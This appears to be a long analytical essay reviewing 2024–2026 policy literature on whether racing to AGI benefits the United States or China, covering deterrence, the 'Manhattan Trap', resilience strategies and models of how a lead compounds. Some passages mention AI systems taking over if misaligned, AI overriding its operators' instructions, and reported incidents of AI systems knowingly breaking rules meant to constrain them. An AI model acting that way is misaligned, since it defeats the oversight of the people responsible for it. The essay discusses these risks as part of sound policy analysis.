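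A year later, in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) used the five races to ask what happens after somebody wins the first one. The winner would collect benefits year by year rather than all at once, and would also suffer harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson argues that the country with the largest total benefit after subtracting these harms would do best, and that this could be a country that finished second.

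In an invented example, Arden reaches AGI three years before Brise. AGI gives each country 10 units of benefit a year, but Arden loses 8 of them to accidents, while Brise, which has prepared better, loses 5. Arden therefore gains 2 units a year and Brise gains 5. Five years after Arden reaches AGI, both have gained 10 units in total, and from then on Brise is ahead. If Arden's accidents also set Brise back 1 unit a year before Brise has AGI, Brise needs one more year to overtake.

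Jackson's argument gives governments a reason to invest in safety even if they care only about competition. But the example assumes that AGI is worth the same amount each year and that Arden does nothing to keep Brise behind. If the value of AGI doubled every year while accident costs stayed at 8, Arden could be far ahead before Brise started. Jackson deliberately concentrates on futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and sets aside the extreme case in which the first mover gains a massive and durable advantage. The argument shows how a runner-up could win if the first mover gains no such advantage, but gives little reason to expect that.

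### The reply that AGI is not like electricity

The best reply to the diffusion argument is that an AGI, unlike earlier technologies, could improve itself and help people to adopt it. It could design better equipment, redraw the plan of a factory and teach the workers to use what was new. It could also work on its own successor, as the compounding argument expects. It might even need less reorganisation than electricity did, because a company could give it a job that a person already does on a computer.

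There is some evidence that AI spreads quickly. The Cipher Brief reports that ByteDance's Chinese chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users. But rebuilding a hospital's procedures around a chatbot can take years, even though people can start using one in an afternoon.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* extends the reply by examining whether a leader in AI could dominate through growth, without attacking anyone. *Situational Awareness* describes growth of tens of percent a year as plausible once robots can do physical work. Suppose the leading country begins with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After ten years, it produces about 3.4 times as much as the rest of the world combined. If the others reach the same growth rate after two years, its share stops rising at about 35 percent. The leader's gain therefore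 depends mostly on how long the others take to copy it, although even quick copying might not be enough if growth kept accelerating.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies three disagreements behind the very different growth forecasts. They concern whether AI will keep failing at some simple tasks while excelling at difficult ones, how much institutions will slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation itself. Evidence could help to settle all three. If AI does automate innovation but institutions remain slow, the leader could produce many inventions without much change to its economy.

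A country that outgrew all the others would be very powerful even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. It could outbid its rivals for allies, set the terms of trade and buy much of what it wanted, although it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state. But the growth argument excludes, by design, the question of whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead. A nuclear-armed rival whose share of the world economy shrank every year might well consider using force.

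## The case that racing defeats itself and creates the race it fears

Some writers argue that racing to AGI is self-defeating, because a rival might use force to stop a country from pulling ahead, and the country could then lose the security it wanted. Many of them also argue that belief in a race is self-fulfilling, because a state that prepares to race can persuade its rival to do the same. Either argument could be right without the other. A race could be real from the start and still ruin whoever won it, or a government could frighten its rival into a race and then win it comfortably.

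### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the self-defeating argument in detail. Their title refers to proposals for an American programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They write about superintelligence because they think a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, whoever built it first. Their reasoning has six steps:

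1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and know what superintelligence would do.
3. A state that expects its rival to finish first therefore has reason to attack or sabotage the rival's project, and has to do so before the project succeeds.
4. Only a very fast leap in capability could put one state so far ahead of all the others, and people are most likely to lose control of AI during such a leap. A system that can defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if control failed.
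5. If control holds, the few people who command the system will have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.
6. Racing makes all these dangers worse, because it demands speed and secrecy.

According to this argument, a state that races to build AGI to protect its survival puts that survival at risk, and both sides would do better to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two steps of their argument from the racers and don't defend them, because they are trying to show that the racers' position fails by its own standards. Someone who rejects the first premise, as James Fearon probably would, has little reason to race for superintelligence. Someone who accepts it has to consider that China's leaders may accept it too, and ask what they would do about an American project. Katzke and Futerman also don't need to estimate how likely loss of control is, since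 they claim only that it is more likely and more harmful if the racers are right about the prize.

An internal critique applies only to people who hold the premises. A government can want better chips, safer networks and a useful lead in military AI without believing in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that it can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so their argument wouldn't count against most of what Kahl and Mitre recommend.

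Katzke and Futerman imagine a limited Chinese attack on the United States, aimed at data centres and chip factories and using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons. Although the United States could destroy China, China's leaders could hope that Washington would not start a full nuclear war in response, and prefer that gamble to permanent vulnerability. RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing describes similar fears.

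China could also try to steal the technology. If its spies can copy the American system, the United States loses its lead, but if security is good enough to keep them out, China has less to lose by attacking. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

The fifth step fits the premises less well than the others. Concentrated power at home doesn't necessarily threaten a state's survival, and some leaders would welcome it. Katzke and Futerman are thinking mainly of Americans who want to race to protect liberal democracy, and they point out that a fast, secret project would have little democratic oversight. That is a serious problem for those Americans, but it gives the Chinese Communist Party no reason to hold back. The party's leaders would worry instead that whoever ran the project might use it to remove them.

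### More dangers and a new set of scores

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the four assumptions they find behind racing, including that of a decisive advantage. They then describe five routes to catastrophe. An AGI with the wrong goals could take over. A person or group could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A state could start a war to stop a rival's project. A series of disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. Or people could gradually hand control to AI systems that each do what their own users want.

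Solving the alignment problem, that is, getting AI systems to act as their users or designers intend, would remove only the first of the five routes. Many racers expect to deal with the danger this way, but the other four routes call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build, especially in a democracy.

Racers can reply that faster progress also helps safety researchers, who need powerful AI to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which help a developer who can stop when a system fails, but a developer in a race may feel unable to stop.

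Katzke and Futerman summarise the argument by changing the scores in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state at each stage, with their scores in the last column. Only the order of the scores within each column matters.

| Outcome for a state | Racing view | Counting the dangers | Doubting the prize | Counting the gains from restraint | Katzke and Futerman |
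|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only it races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing. The third column reflects doubts about whether the winner could get far enough ahead to dominate. In that column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The dangers and the doubts together are not enough to change the advice.

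The advice changes in the fourth column, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a higher value to mutual restraint because deterrence and cooperation would reduce the dangers. This produces a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The result depends heavily on how much cooperation would help.

They could have reached it sooner. They lower the score for two states racing because of the five dangers but leave the score for racing alone at 4, although a lone racer in a hurry could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman account for these risks and score racing alone much lower than mutual restraint.

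Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the subject with Matthew Rendall in October 2026. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026), they warn the United States of three risks: it could lose the race, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. The first risk is easy to overlook. A race has at most one winner, and a country that provokes one may lose to a faster rival.

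They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes on data centres might not end a programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over work that looks harmless. Leaders might still take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

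War could also come through misjudgement. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

These doubts about a deliberate attack seem reasonable. American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres, and some of their leaders say openly that they are aiming for superintelligence, yet China has not bombed any of the data centres. However, this is only weak evidence against the trap, in which the attack comes when a project looks likely to succeed.

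### Where the trap might fail

A large lead gives a state time to be careful, but it also increases the danger of war. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness argues that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it to make superintelligence safe. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might not attack if it believed it could still win, but that would require a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader chooses to use it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

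The trap is weaker if the leader pulls ahead very suddenly. Suppose the AI of Arden, one of the two invented states, goes from useful to unbeatable in three weeks. The leaders of Brise, its rival, might spend those weeks arguing about whether the reports were true. Arden would be safer from the attack in the third step because Brise would have less time to launch it. But the control problem in the fourth step would be much harder, because Arden would have only three weeks to find out whether it could control what it had built.

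If the lead grows gradually instead, Katzke and Futerman expect the rival to see the result coming and intervene early. They also expect the technology to spread across borders before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

A rival that can't detect the project has no reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think a project this large would be nearly impossible to hide, because a rival could watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. But a rival that sees a large data centre may not know what it is for, because companies also use them for ordinary products. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a superintelligence project would be harder to identify if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

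Secrecy would let fewer outsiders check the AI or the people in charge of it. It would also make an agreement harder to reach, because hiding clues from spies would hide many of the same clues from inspectors. A rival that knows it is missing something may also assume the worst.

The rival might also see the project without understanding its importance. Katzke and Futerman reply that nobody then needs to race, since the point of racing is to beat a rival that is trying to get there first. But a government could expect its rival to understand in two years, and could want to finish before then. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to recognize AGI's importance, so he could accept that China is not racing today and still want the United States to hurry.

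If alignment proves easy, the danger of losing control would shrink, but the danger of war might grow, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys Washington is a more frightening weapon than one that might not. An AI that simply obeyed its operators would also make a coup at home easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions to do the same.

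Easy alignment would weaken the trap considerably. If China also seemed unlikely to attack, only the domestic danger would remain, and a government that cared mainly about its own survival might accept that danger. But alignment does not look easy so far. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

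### How belief in a race could cause one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to examine talk of an AI race as a danger separate from the race itself. They worried that such talk, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from a perceived race that made everyone rush unsafe AI into use.

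Talk can turn into a race through a security dilemma, a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Suppose Brise uses AI mainly in its factories and has no AGI project:

1. Arden's president announces that AGI will bring lasting dominance, that Brise is racing for it, and that Arden has to get there first. The president only wants to keep Arden safe.
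2. Brise's generals have no way to check the president's motives. If the speech is right about AGI, Arden is building a weapon that Brise could not resist.
3. Brise opens an AGI laboratory and hides it so that Arden will not sabotage it.
4. Arden's spies notice that some of Brise's best researchers have stopped publishing. They can't tell how far the work has got, so they assume the worst.
5. Arden hides more of its own work and cuts its safety testing from six months to two. Brise hears of this and does the same.

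The president's claim that Brise was racing was false at the time of the speech but is now true. Nobody had to lie or want a war for this to happen. Those who said Brise was racing may now cite its laboratory as proof that they were right all along.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing can persuade a rival that it has to race to avoid being dominated and that mutual restraint is impossible. The second belief may be especially hard to correct, because a government that thinks talks are hopeless has little reason to start them.

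The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that aggressive American efforts to slow China's AI companies risk provoking a conflict and could undo progress towards a shared framework for AI safety.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in recent work, that China has not joined the race the United States describes. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. If he is right, the two countries are still near the beginning of the spiral and could stop it.

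Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts an early case. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The argument that fear of a race is self-fulfilling depends on China's leaders believing what Americans say about AGI. If they think it is a sales pitch, they may ignore it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may be slow to go to war over superintelligence because it sounds like science fiction. Leaders who think so will also be slow to race for it. American signals are also mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which is odd if it believes it is in a race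 for survival.

China might also start racing because its leaders can see what American models can do, regardless of how Americans describe AI. In that case, calmer speeches in Washington might only delay the race. A delay could still be valuable if the two countries used the time to improve safety or negotiate.

The argument is hard to test because both sides would cite a Chinese crash programme as evidence, racers saying that China had always intended it and critics that the United States had caused it. The order of events and the reasons Chinese officials gave one another would help to settle the matter. For now there are only hints. Transformer, for example, reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

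The two arguments apply most strongly at different times. The self-fulfilling argument depends on a rival that has not yet started to race. If China is unaware of superintelligence or uninterested in it, an American race could change that. If China is already racing, it is too late to avoid provoking it, but the dangers of the trap, which depend on a rival alarmed enough to attack, are greatest.

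### The reply that restraint would not stop the other side

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still reply that China will carry on if the United States holds back. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that an American pause could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

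Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example that supports this reply. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that puts survival first will therefore go ahead.

The example leaves out war. Suppose going ahead also brings a 15 percent chance that China attacks before the system is finished, with an equally bad result. The total risk of going ahead rises to about 24 percent, so the United States should stop. But if the chance that China would build superintelligence anyway is 40 percent, the United States should go ahead. The trap therefore makes racing much riskier, but not necessarily the worse choice.

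The self-fulfilling argument also applies to this calculation, which assumes that China's decision to race does not depend on American policy. If American racing had raised the chance of a Chinese race from 20 to 40 percent, the 40 percent figure would seem to justify racing, even though American racing had caused the increase.

In a trust dilemma, too, a state that is certain its rival will race should race as well, since racing then scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not take a position on this case, partly because human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. They object that no government is certain to race whatever happens. Taken literally, their final scores make holding back the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three. With Katzke and Futerman's scores, the threshold is one in nine. Grace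 (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that although some companies and governments are plainly hurrying, this does not show that going fast is good for them, even in selfish terms.

The reply is stronger when there are more than two competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. They present this as a reason to fear a race, but it also means that restraint by the United States and China might not be enough. Few of those programmes could afford to compete at the frontier today, though cheaper methods could allow more of them to do so later.

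Some safety measures work even if a rival shows no restraint. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because an AI that follows its government's orders more reliably is also a better weapon, so a government that fears Chinese domination more than an accident might refuse to share.

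## The case for planning without knowing whether the first mover wins

The arguments for and against racing depend on things nobody yet knows, such as how long an AGI lead would last and what China would do if it fell behind. Governments have to set budgets anyway, so some security researchers think planners should look for measures that would be worth having whether or not the first state to reach AGI dominates.

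The case for planning without knowing whether the first mover wins took shape in 2025 and gained support in 2026. Chorev and Predd (2025) note in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six types of strategy and end with some "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation. At a forum described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants thought uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early, since experts' timelines for AGI still varied widely but had shortened. Panellists also cautioned against treating competition with China as a simple or symmetric race. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects AI's influence on geopolitics to depend on how the technology develops.

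Many of the papers taking this position come from RAND, often from the same few people, so the position may be less widespread than one would expect from the number of papers. The Trump administration still talks about winning the race.

### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* shows why this ability matters by imagining that the United States had acquired intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to destroy the bombers on the ground, and Soviet leaders, expecting this, would have been tempted to use them first. Once both countries had missiles on submarines, a surprise attack could no longer disarm the victim, and neither side had to hurry.

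Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage in AI is dangerous whether or not it is correct, because it drives states to race and could drive them to attack. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims to make the American AI industry able to survive an attack, which would give a rival less reason to launch one. It also aims to let the United States quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the rival would gain less by using them. The strategy is not a plan for winning the race, and it would not slow anyone down.

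*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique on an anonymous blog, argues that sprinting requires too much to go right at once. The United States has to reach AGI first, the benefits have to arrive quickly and last, rivals must not attack in the meantime, and society has to cope with the disruption. If each of these five conditions had, say, an independent 80 percent chance of holding (an invented figure), all five would hold only about a third of the time. In reality, the conditions affect one another. For example, benefits that arrived quickly might be more likely to last, but they would also give a rival a stronger reason to attack.

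### What Rideout would have the government do

Karl Mueller had already worked out much of the reasoning in a chapter of the Perry World House collection. The AI race would cause a war only if some government acquired a motive for using force and deterrence then failed. Mueller thinks most writing on the subject concentrates on the motive, but he focuses on three ways of maintaining deterrence. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive to the potential attacker.

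These approaches can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology might calm the rival but would also make it better able to attack. Resilience causes fewer of these conflicts, because a spare data centre poses little threat to anyone.

Rideout relies heavily on resilience. *Analytical Evaluation Report* lists its main proposals:

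1. Harden AI infrastructure, duplicate it and spread it out, and protect the people who work on it.
2. Create a National Intelligence Center for AI to follow rivals' progress, identify destabilising uses of AI and anticipate military threats.
3. Create a Strategic AI Response Agency and coordinate the work through the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, so that countermeasures arrive in time.
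4. Reject large preventive attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure, because they could themselves set off a catastrophic escalation.

The fourth proposal distinguishes Rideout from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan for states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. MAIM requires a state to recognise when its rival is getting close to dominance, and Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state could do this reliably.

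In the earlier chapter, Mueller also advised the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, and to talk to China about reducing risks that both countries face. The first piece of advice is hard for Washington to follow because AI companies influence what people expect from AGI more than the government does, and they have investors to attract.

Mueller notes in a footnote that resilience also has a weakness, because it deters only attackers who stand to lose something by attacking. Suppose Brise would gain 100 by crippling the AI industry of its rival, Arden, and Arden's precautions have cut the chance of success to 5 percent. Brise's expected gain is 5. A missile strike would not be worthwhile if Brise lost 50 to retaliation, but a cyberattack that took resources worth 1 would be, unless Arden could trace it to Brise and retaliate. Mueller therefore considers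 the ability to trace covert attacks unequivocally desirable.

Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy". *Analytical Evaluation Report* casts doubt on this, because duplicate facilities, new agencies and diverted engineers could all slow down American AI companies. Mueller had acknowledged in 2025 that many defences are expensive, that a country pays for most of them in advance, and that private companies may resist them. But the American AI industry is already large and varied enough to be hard to cripple, so the government would not have to start from nothing. Rideout could cost less than a crash programme and still cost enough for companies to object.

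According to the same critique, the plans for an intelligence centre contain a contradiction. If nobody can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, it is unclear how the centre could spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. It could plausibly spot drones or missile defences, because a rival has to test them, manufacture them in large numbers and train people to use them, all of which is harder to hide than progress inside a laboratory. But there may be no visible sign of cyberweapons until the rival uses them, and Jim Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" depends on cyberweapons.

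China might also interpret American precautions as preparation for a confrontation. This worry is reasonable, because a government planning to attack would protect its data centres too. The worry applies more to the countermeasures than to the spare data centres, because a defence that stopped most of a rival's missiles would also weaken the rival's deterrent.

### Three questions and eight worlds

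Frelinger and Mueller offer one strategy for many futures, while Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman consider what the best strategy would be in each. Their essay first appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, and Kritik Bakis later reposted it. Sullivan had been the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman was a law student who had built AI systems for the government.

The table sorts the essay's eight worlds by its three questions, which concern superintelligence, copying and China's plans. For each world, it gives the essay's number in brackets and the main American policy that Sullivan and Feldman suggest.

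| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | (1) Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, and manage the risks with China | (2) Protect the lead, go more slowly where safety requires it, and give allies secure access |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | (3) Race defensively, strengthen the country against AI-enabled attacks, and cooperate to keep AI from rogue actors | (4) Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences, and invest in robotics |
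| **AI levels off, hard to copy** | (5) Fund research steadily, keep export controls, and spread AI quickly through industry and the military | (6) Use a comfortable lead to improve medicine, education and industry, and share safe systems abroad |
| **AI levels off, easy to copy** | (7) Match China's pace of innovation, spread American systems abroad, and perhaps publish safe models | (8) Let expected revenue guide investment, and make American and allied systems the global default |

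If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, it matters a great deal whether China is racing to build it. If China isn't, there is little case for a new Manhattan Project, and the United States can slow down for safety without waiting for an agreement.

Easy copying makes secrecy less useful and resilience more useful, but it doesn't necessarily end the race. In World Three, a country that waited to copy its rival's superintelligence would be vulnerable until it caught up, and if progress kept compounding, even a short wait could put it at a serious disadvantage. The value of export controls would depend on why copying was easy. Export controls would be essentially useless if China had developed its own advanced chips, but they could still delay it if it was copying through theft or distillation.

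If AI levels off, the government can worry less about losing control of it and more about people misusing it. Adoption becomes much more important, and even models well behind the frontier could win a large share of the world market if they were cheap and worked well with other systems.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then identify which policies would work in several worlds, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if their guess was wrong. A research budget is much easier to change than a decision to publish a model, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. Publishing may be sensible in World Seven, where rivals would soon copy the model anyway, but if the government turned out to be in World One, it would have given away something it should have guarded.

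They also want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the time rivals need to copy breakthroughs, and Chinese investment. Dewar and colleagues recommend signposts like these, which RAND's eight futures lack. But investment figures would need careful interpretation, because Sullivan and Feldman suspect that China might occasionally produce a large model just to make the United States spend more on the frontier.

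The three questions are connected. Sullivan and Feldman admit that China will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is moving and how hard it is to copy. In World Two, they expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence. If a government plans for a comfortable lead and succeeds, its success could therefore put it in World One.

The framework also varies only part of the race assumption. It leaves open whether an advantage would last and whether a rival is racing, but not whether people can control superintelligence or whether mutual restraint is possible. Sullivan and Feldman discuss both, and suggest that a future version could distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. That distinction might matter more than any of the framework's existing three, because the advice to consider a new Manhattan Project in World One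 would be terrible if nobody could control a superintelligence.

### Why the camps talk past each other

Sullivan and Feldman think many arguments about AI go unresolved because people are assuming different futures. A senator who wants to spend heavily on frontier research may be assuming World One, while an official who would rather sell American systems abroad may be assuming World Seven. Both could be right about the world they assume, and they would make more progress by first discussing which world is likely.

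Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement about goals instead. In an introduction to a Chinese translation of the paper, Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that regards AI as an existential threat. Their dispute tends to hide a shared concern about how people can keep the ability to direct their own future. Domination by either a foreign power or an AI would take that ability away.

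Predd and colleagues argue that preserving human agency requires both institutions and ways of living with AI that leave people with meaningful choices, and a security system stable enough to let rival states build those institutions. States need to work on both at the same time, because a government that expects an attack next year will put its effort into weapons, and a stable balance between states would be worth little if people had already handed their decisions to machines.

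According to Yuan, the paper also argues that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a future in which they can no longer decide their own course.

But agreeing to preserve choices doesn't settle how to do it. People who favour racing will say that falling behind China would take those choices away, while people who favour a pause will say the same about building an AI nobody can control. They disagree about the facts, so they would still need something like Sullivan and Feldman's questions, expanded to cover control. A shared goal is most useful for measures that both camps already have reason to support. For example, racers want to protect AI models from theft to preserve the American lead, and people who fear AI want to keep the models away from reckless developers.

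### When a lead compounds too quickly to ride out

Resilience may not be enough if the leader's AI keeps improving itself, as in the compounding argument. *Analytical Evaluation Report* calls this the largest gap in Rideout. A country could protect all its data centres and still fall so far behind that they no longer mattered, in which case riding out the transition would only postpone its decline.

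The comparison with the Cold War depends on states having time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that technology used to advance slowly enough for rivals to secure their nuclear forces before anyone could destroy them. A government that used AI to automate its military research might move decades ahead before its rival could respond.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that nuclear deterrence has lasted because overcoming it was too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $10 million and stopping it costs $30 million, the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. If AI-run factories cut the cost of stopping one to $5 million, the defender gains the advantage, unless the attacker's AI makes missiles cheaper too. A large gap in AI capabilities could therefore undermine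 the deterrence that Rideout tries to imitate.

RAND itself has published a version of this objection. *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI*, an essay listed in its *Research and Commentary*, suggests that the United States and its rivals may have to build the parts of a new security system in advance.

As far as *Analytical Evaluation Report* describes their answer, Frelinger and Mueller argue that AGI's benefits may spread gradually, that organisations will be slow to use it, and that fast followers may catch up. According to the critique, they give too little attention to the case in which none of this happens. In 2025, Mueller assumed that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. The acceleration that Dario Amodei described in September 2026 makes the assumption about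 AGI's arrival look less safe. The assumption about its spread is more plausible, but if it also proved wrong, Rideout would have much less time to work.

An argument published in Lawfare gives planners a reason to protect nuclear deterrence even if they don't know whether the first mover would win. It holds that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in grave danger, whoever wins. The second point does not quite show that winning is unimportant, because the danger could still be much greater for the loser.

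The objection is also weaker for a leader than for a follower. Frelinger and Mueller are writing for the United States, which is currently ahead, and they want to avoid disrupting its progress. If a lead compounds, a resilient leader can keep improving after an attack that might otherwise have stopped it. A country that is behind gets no such benefit. If leads compound quickly, it would need to copy the leader's technology, rely on an ally that had it, or reach an agreement before the gap became too wide. Such an agreement might resemble the mutual restraint that Michael Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

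## Whether an early lead would last

A country that plans to withstand a rival's breakthrough needs time to respond, and it has less time the faster the leader pulls away. Analysts usually state a lead in months, but a six-month lead can be worth very little if AI is improving steadily and a great deal if progress is speeding up.

### What six months could be worth

Suppose AI capability in two invented states, Arden and Brise, follows the same growth curve, with Brise six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, Arden's AI stays twice as capable as Brise's for as long as the exponential growth continues.

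If better AI speeds up AI research enough, the growth rate itself keeps rising, as in the curve 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. When Arden is 12 months from *T*, Brise, six months behind, is 18 months from it, so Arden's AI is 18/12 = 1.5 times as capable. When Arden is one month away, Brise is seven months away, and Arden's AI is seven times as capable.

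This is an illustration, not a forecast. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth would have to fall below the curve before *T*. Brise stays six months behind throughout, so an analyst who measured only the lag would miss the growth in Arden's advantage.

Brise could shorten the lag by copying Arden's systems, but copying takes time. If Brise's engineers needed four months to work out how one of those systems was built, that would be quick by today's standards. But if Arden made as much progress in those months as would ordinarily take ten years, the copy would be obsolete by the time Brise finished it. Brise's own AI would help, though probably not enough if it was much weaker than Arden's.

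### How RAND models a lead

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma, models two economies, a leader and a follower, in which the lead can shrink as well as grow. The model tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much computing hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

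Call these gaps *Q*, *D* and *H*, and the gap in income per person *Y*. With some of Sytsma's symbols simplified, the first three change at these rates:

- Quality: *Q*′ = φ + *aQ* + β × min(*D*, *H*)
- Deployment: *D*′ = ξ + *bD* + ρ*Q* − τ × max(*D* − *H*, 0)
- Hardware: *H*′ = ψ + *cH* + μ*Y*

The head start consists of three terms, φ, ξ and ψ, which widen the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. After that, the size of the gaps depends on the other terms.

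The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink without the influence of the other two. A negative rate means that the follower gradually closes the gap, for example by copying. If *a* is −0.14, the quality gap halves every five years. If *a* is positive, the quality gap widens because better AI helps to build better AI.

The remaining terms connect the gaps. A country learns from deploying AI, at a rate β, but only from systems it has the hardware to run. Better AI leads to wider use, at a rate ρ. τ holds deployment back when it exceeds the available hardware, and μ measures how much a higher income speeds up investment in hardware. Income depends on quality, deployment and ordinary capital. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, *Y* is *Q* + *D*, or *Q* + *H* when hardware is the limit.

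A lead can grow by itself in three ways:

1. Self-improving AI: *a* is above zero.
2. Learning from deployment: βρ is greater than *ab*. Deployment improves the AI, and better AI spreads further, faster than the follower can catch up.
3. Reinvestment: βμ is greater than *a*(*c* + μ). The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it deploy more, learn more and earn more.

To see the effect of the first, *a*, on its own, suppose the leader's AI starts out 1.5 times as good as the follower's. If *a* is −0.14, the ratio falls to about 1.1 after ten years. If *a* is 0.1, it rises to 3 after ten years and 20 after twenty. If *a* is 0.3, it passes 100 in about eight years.

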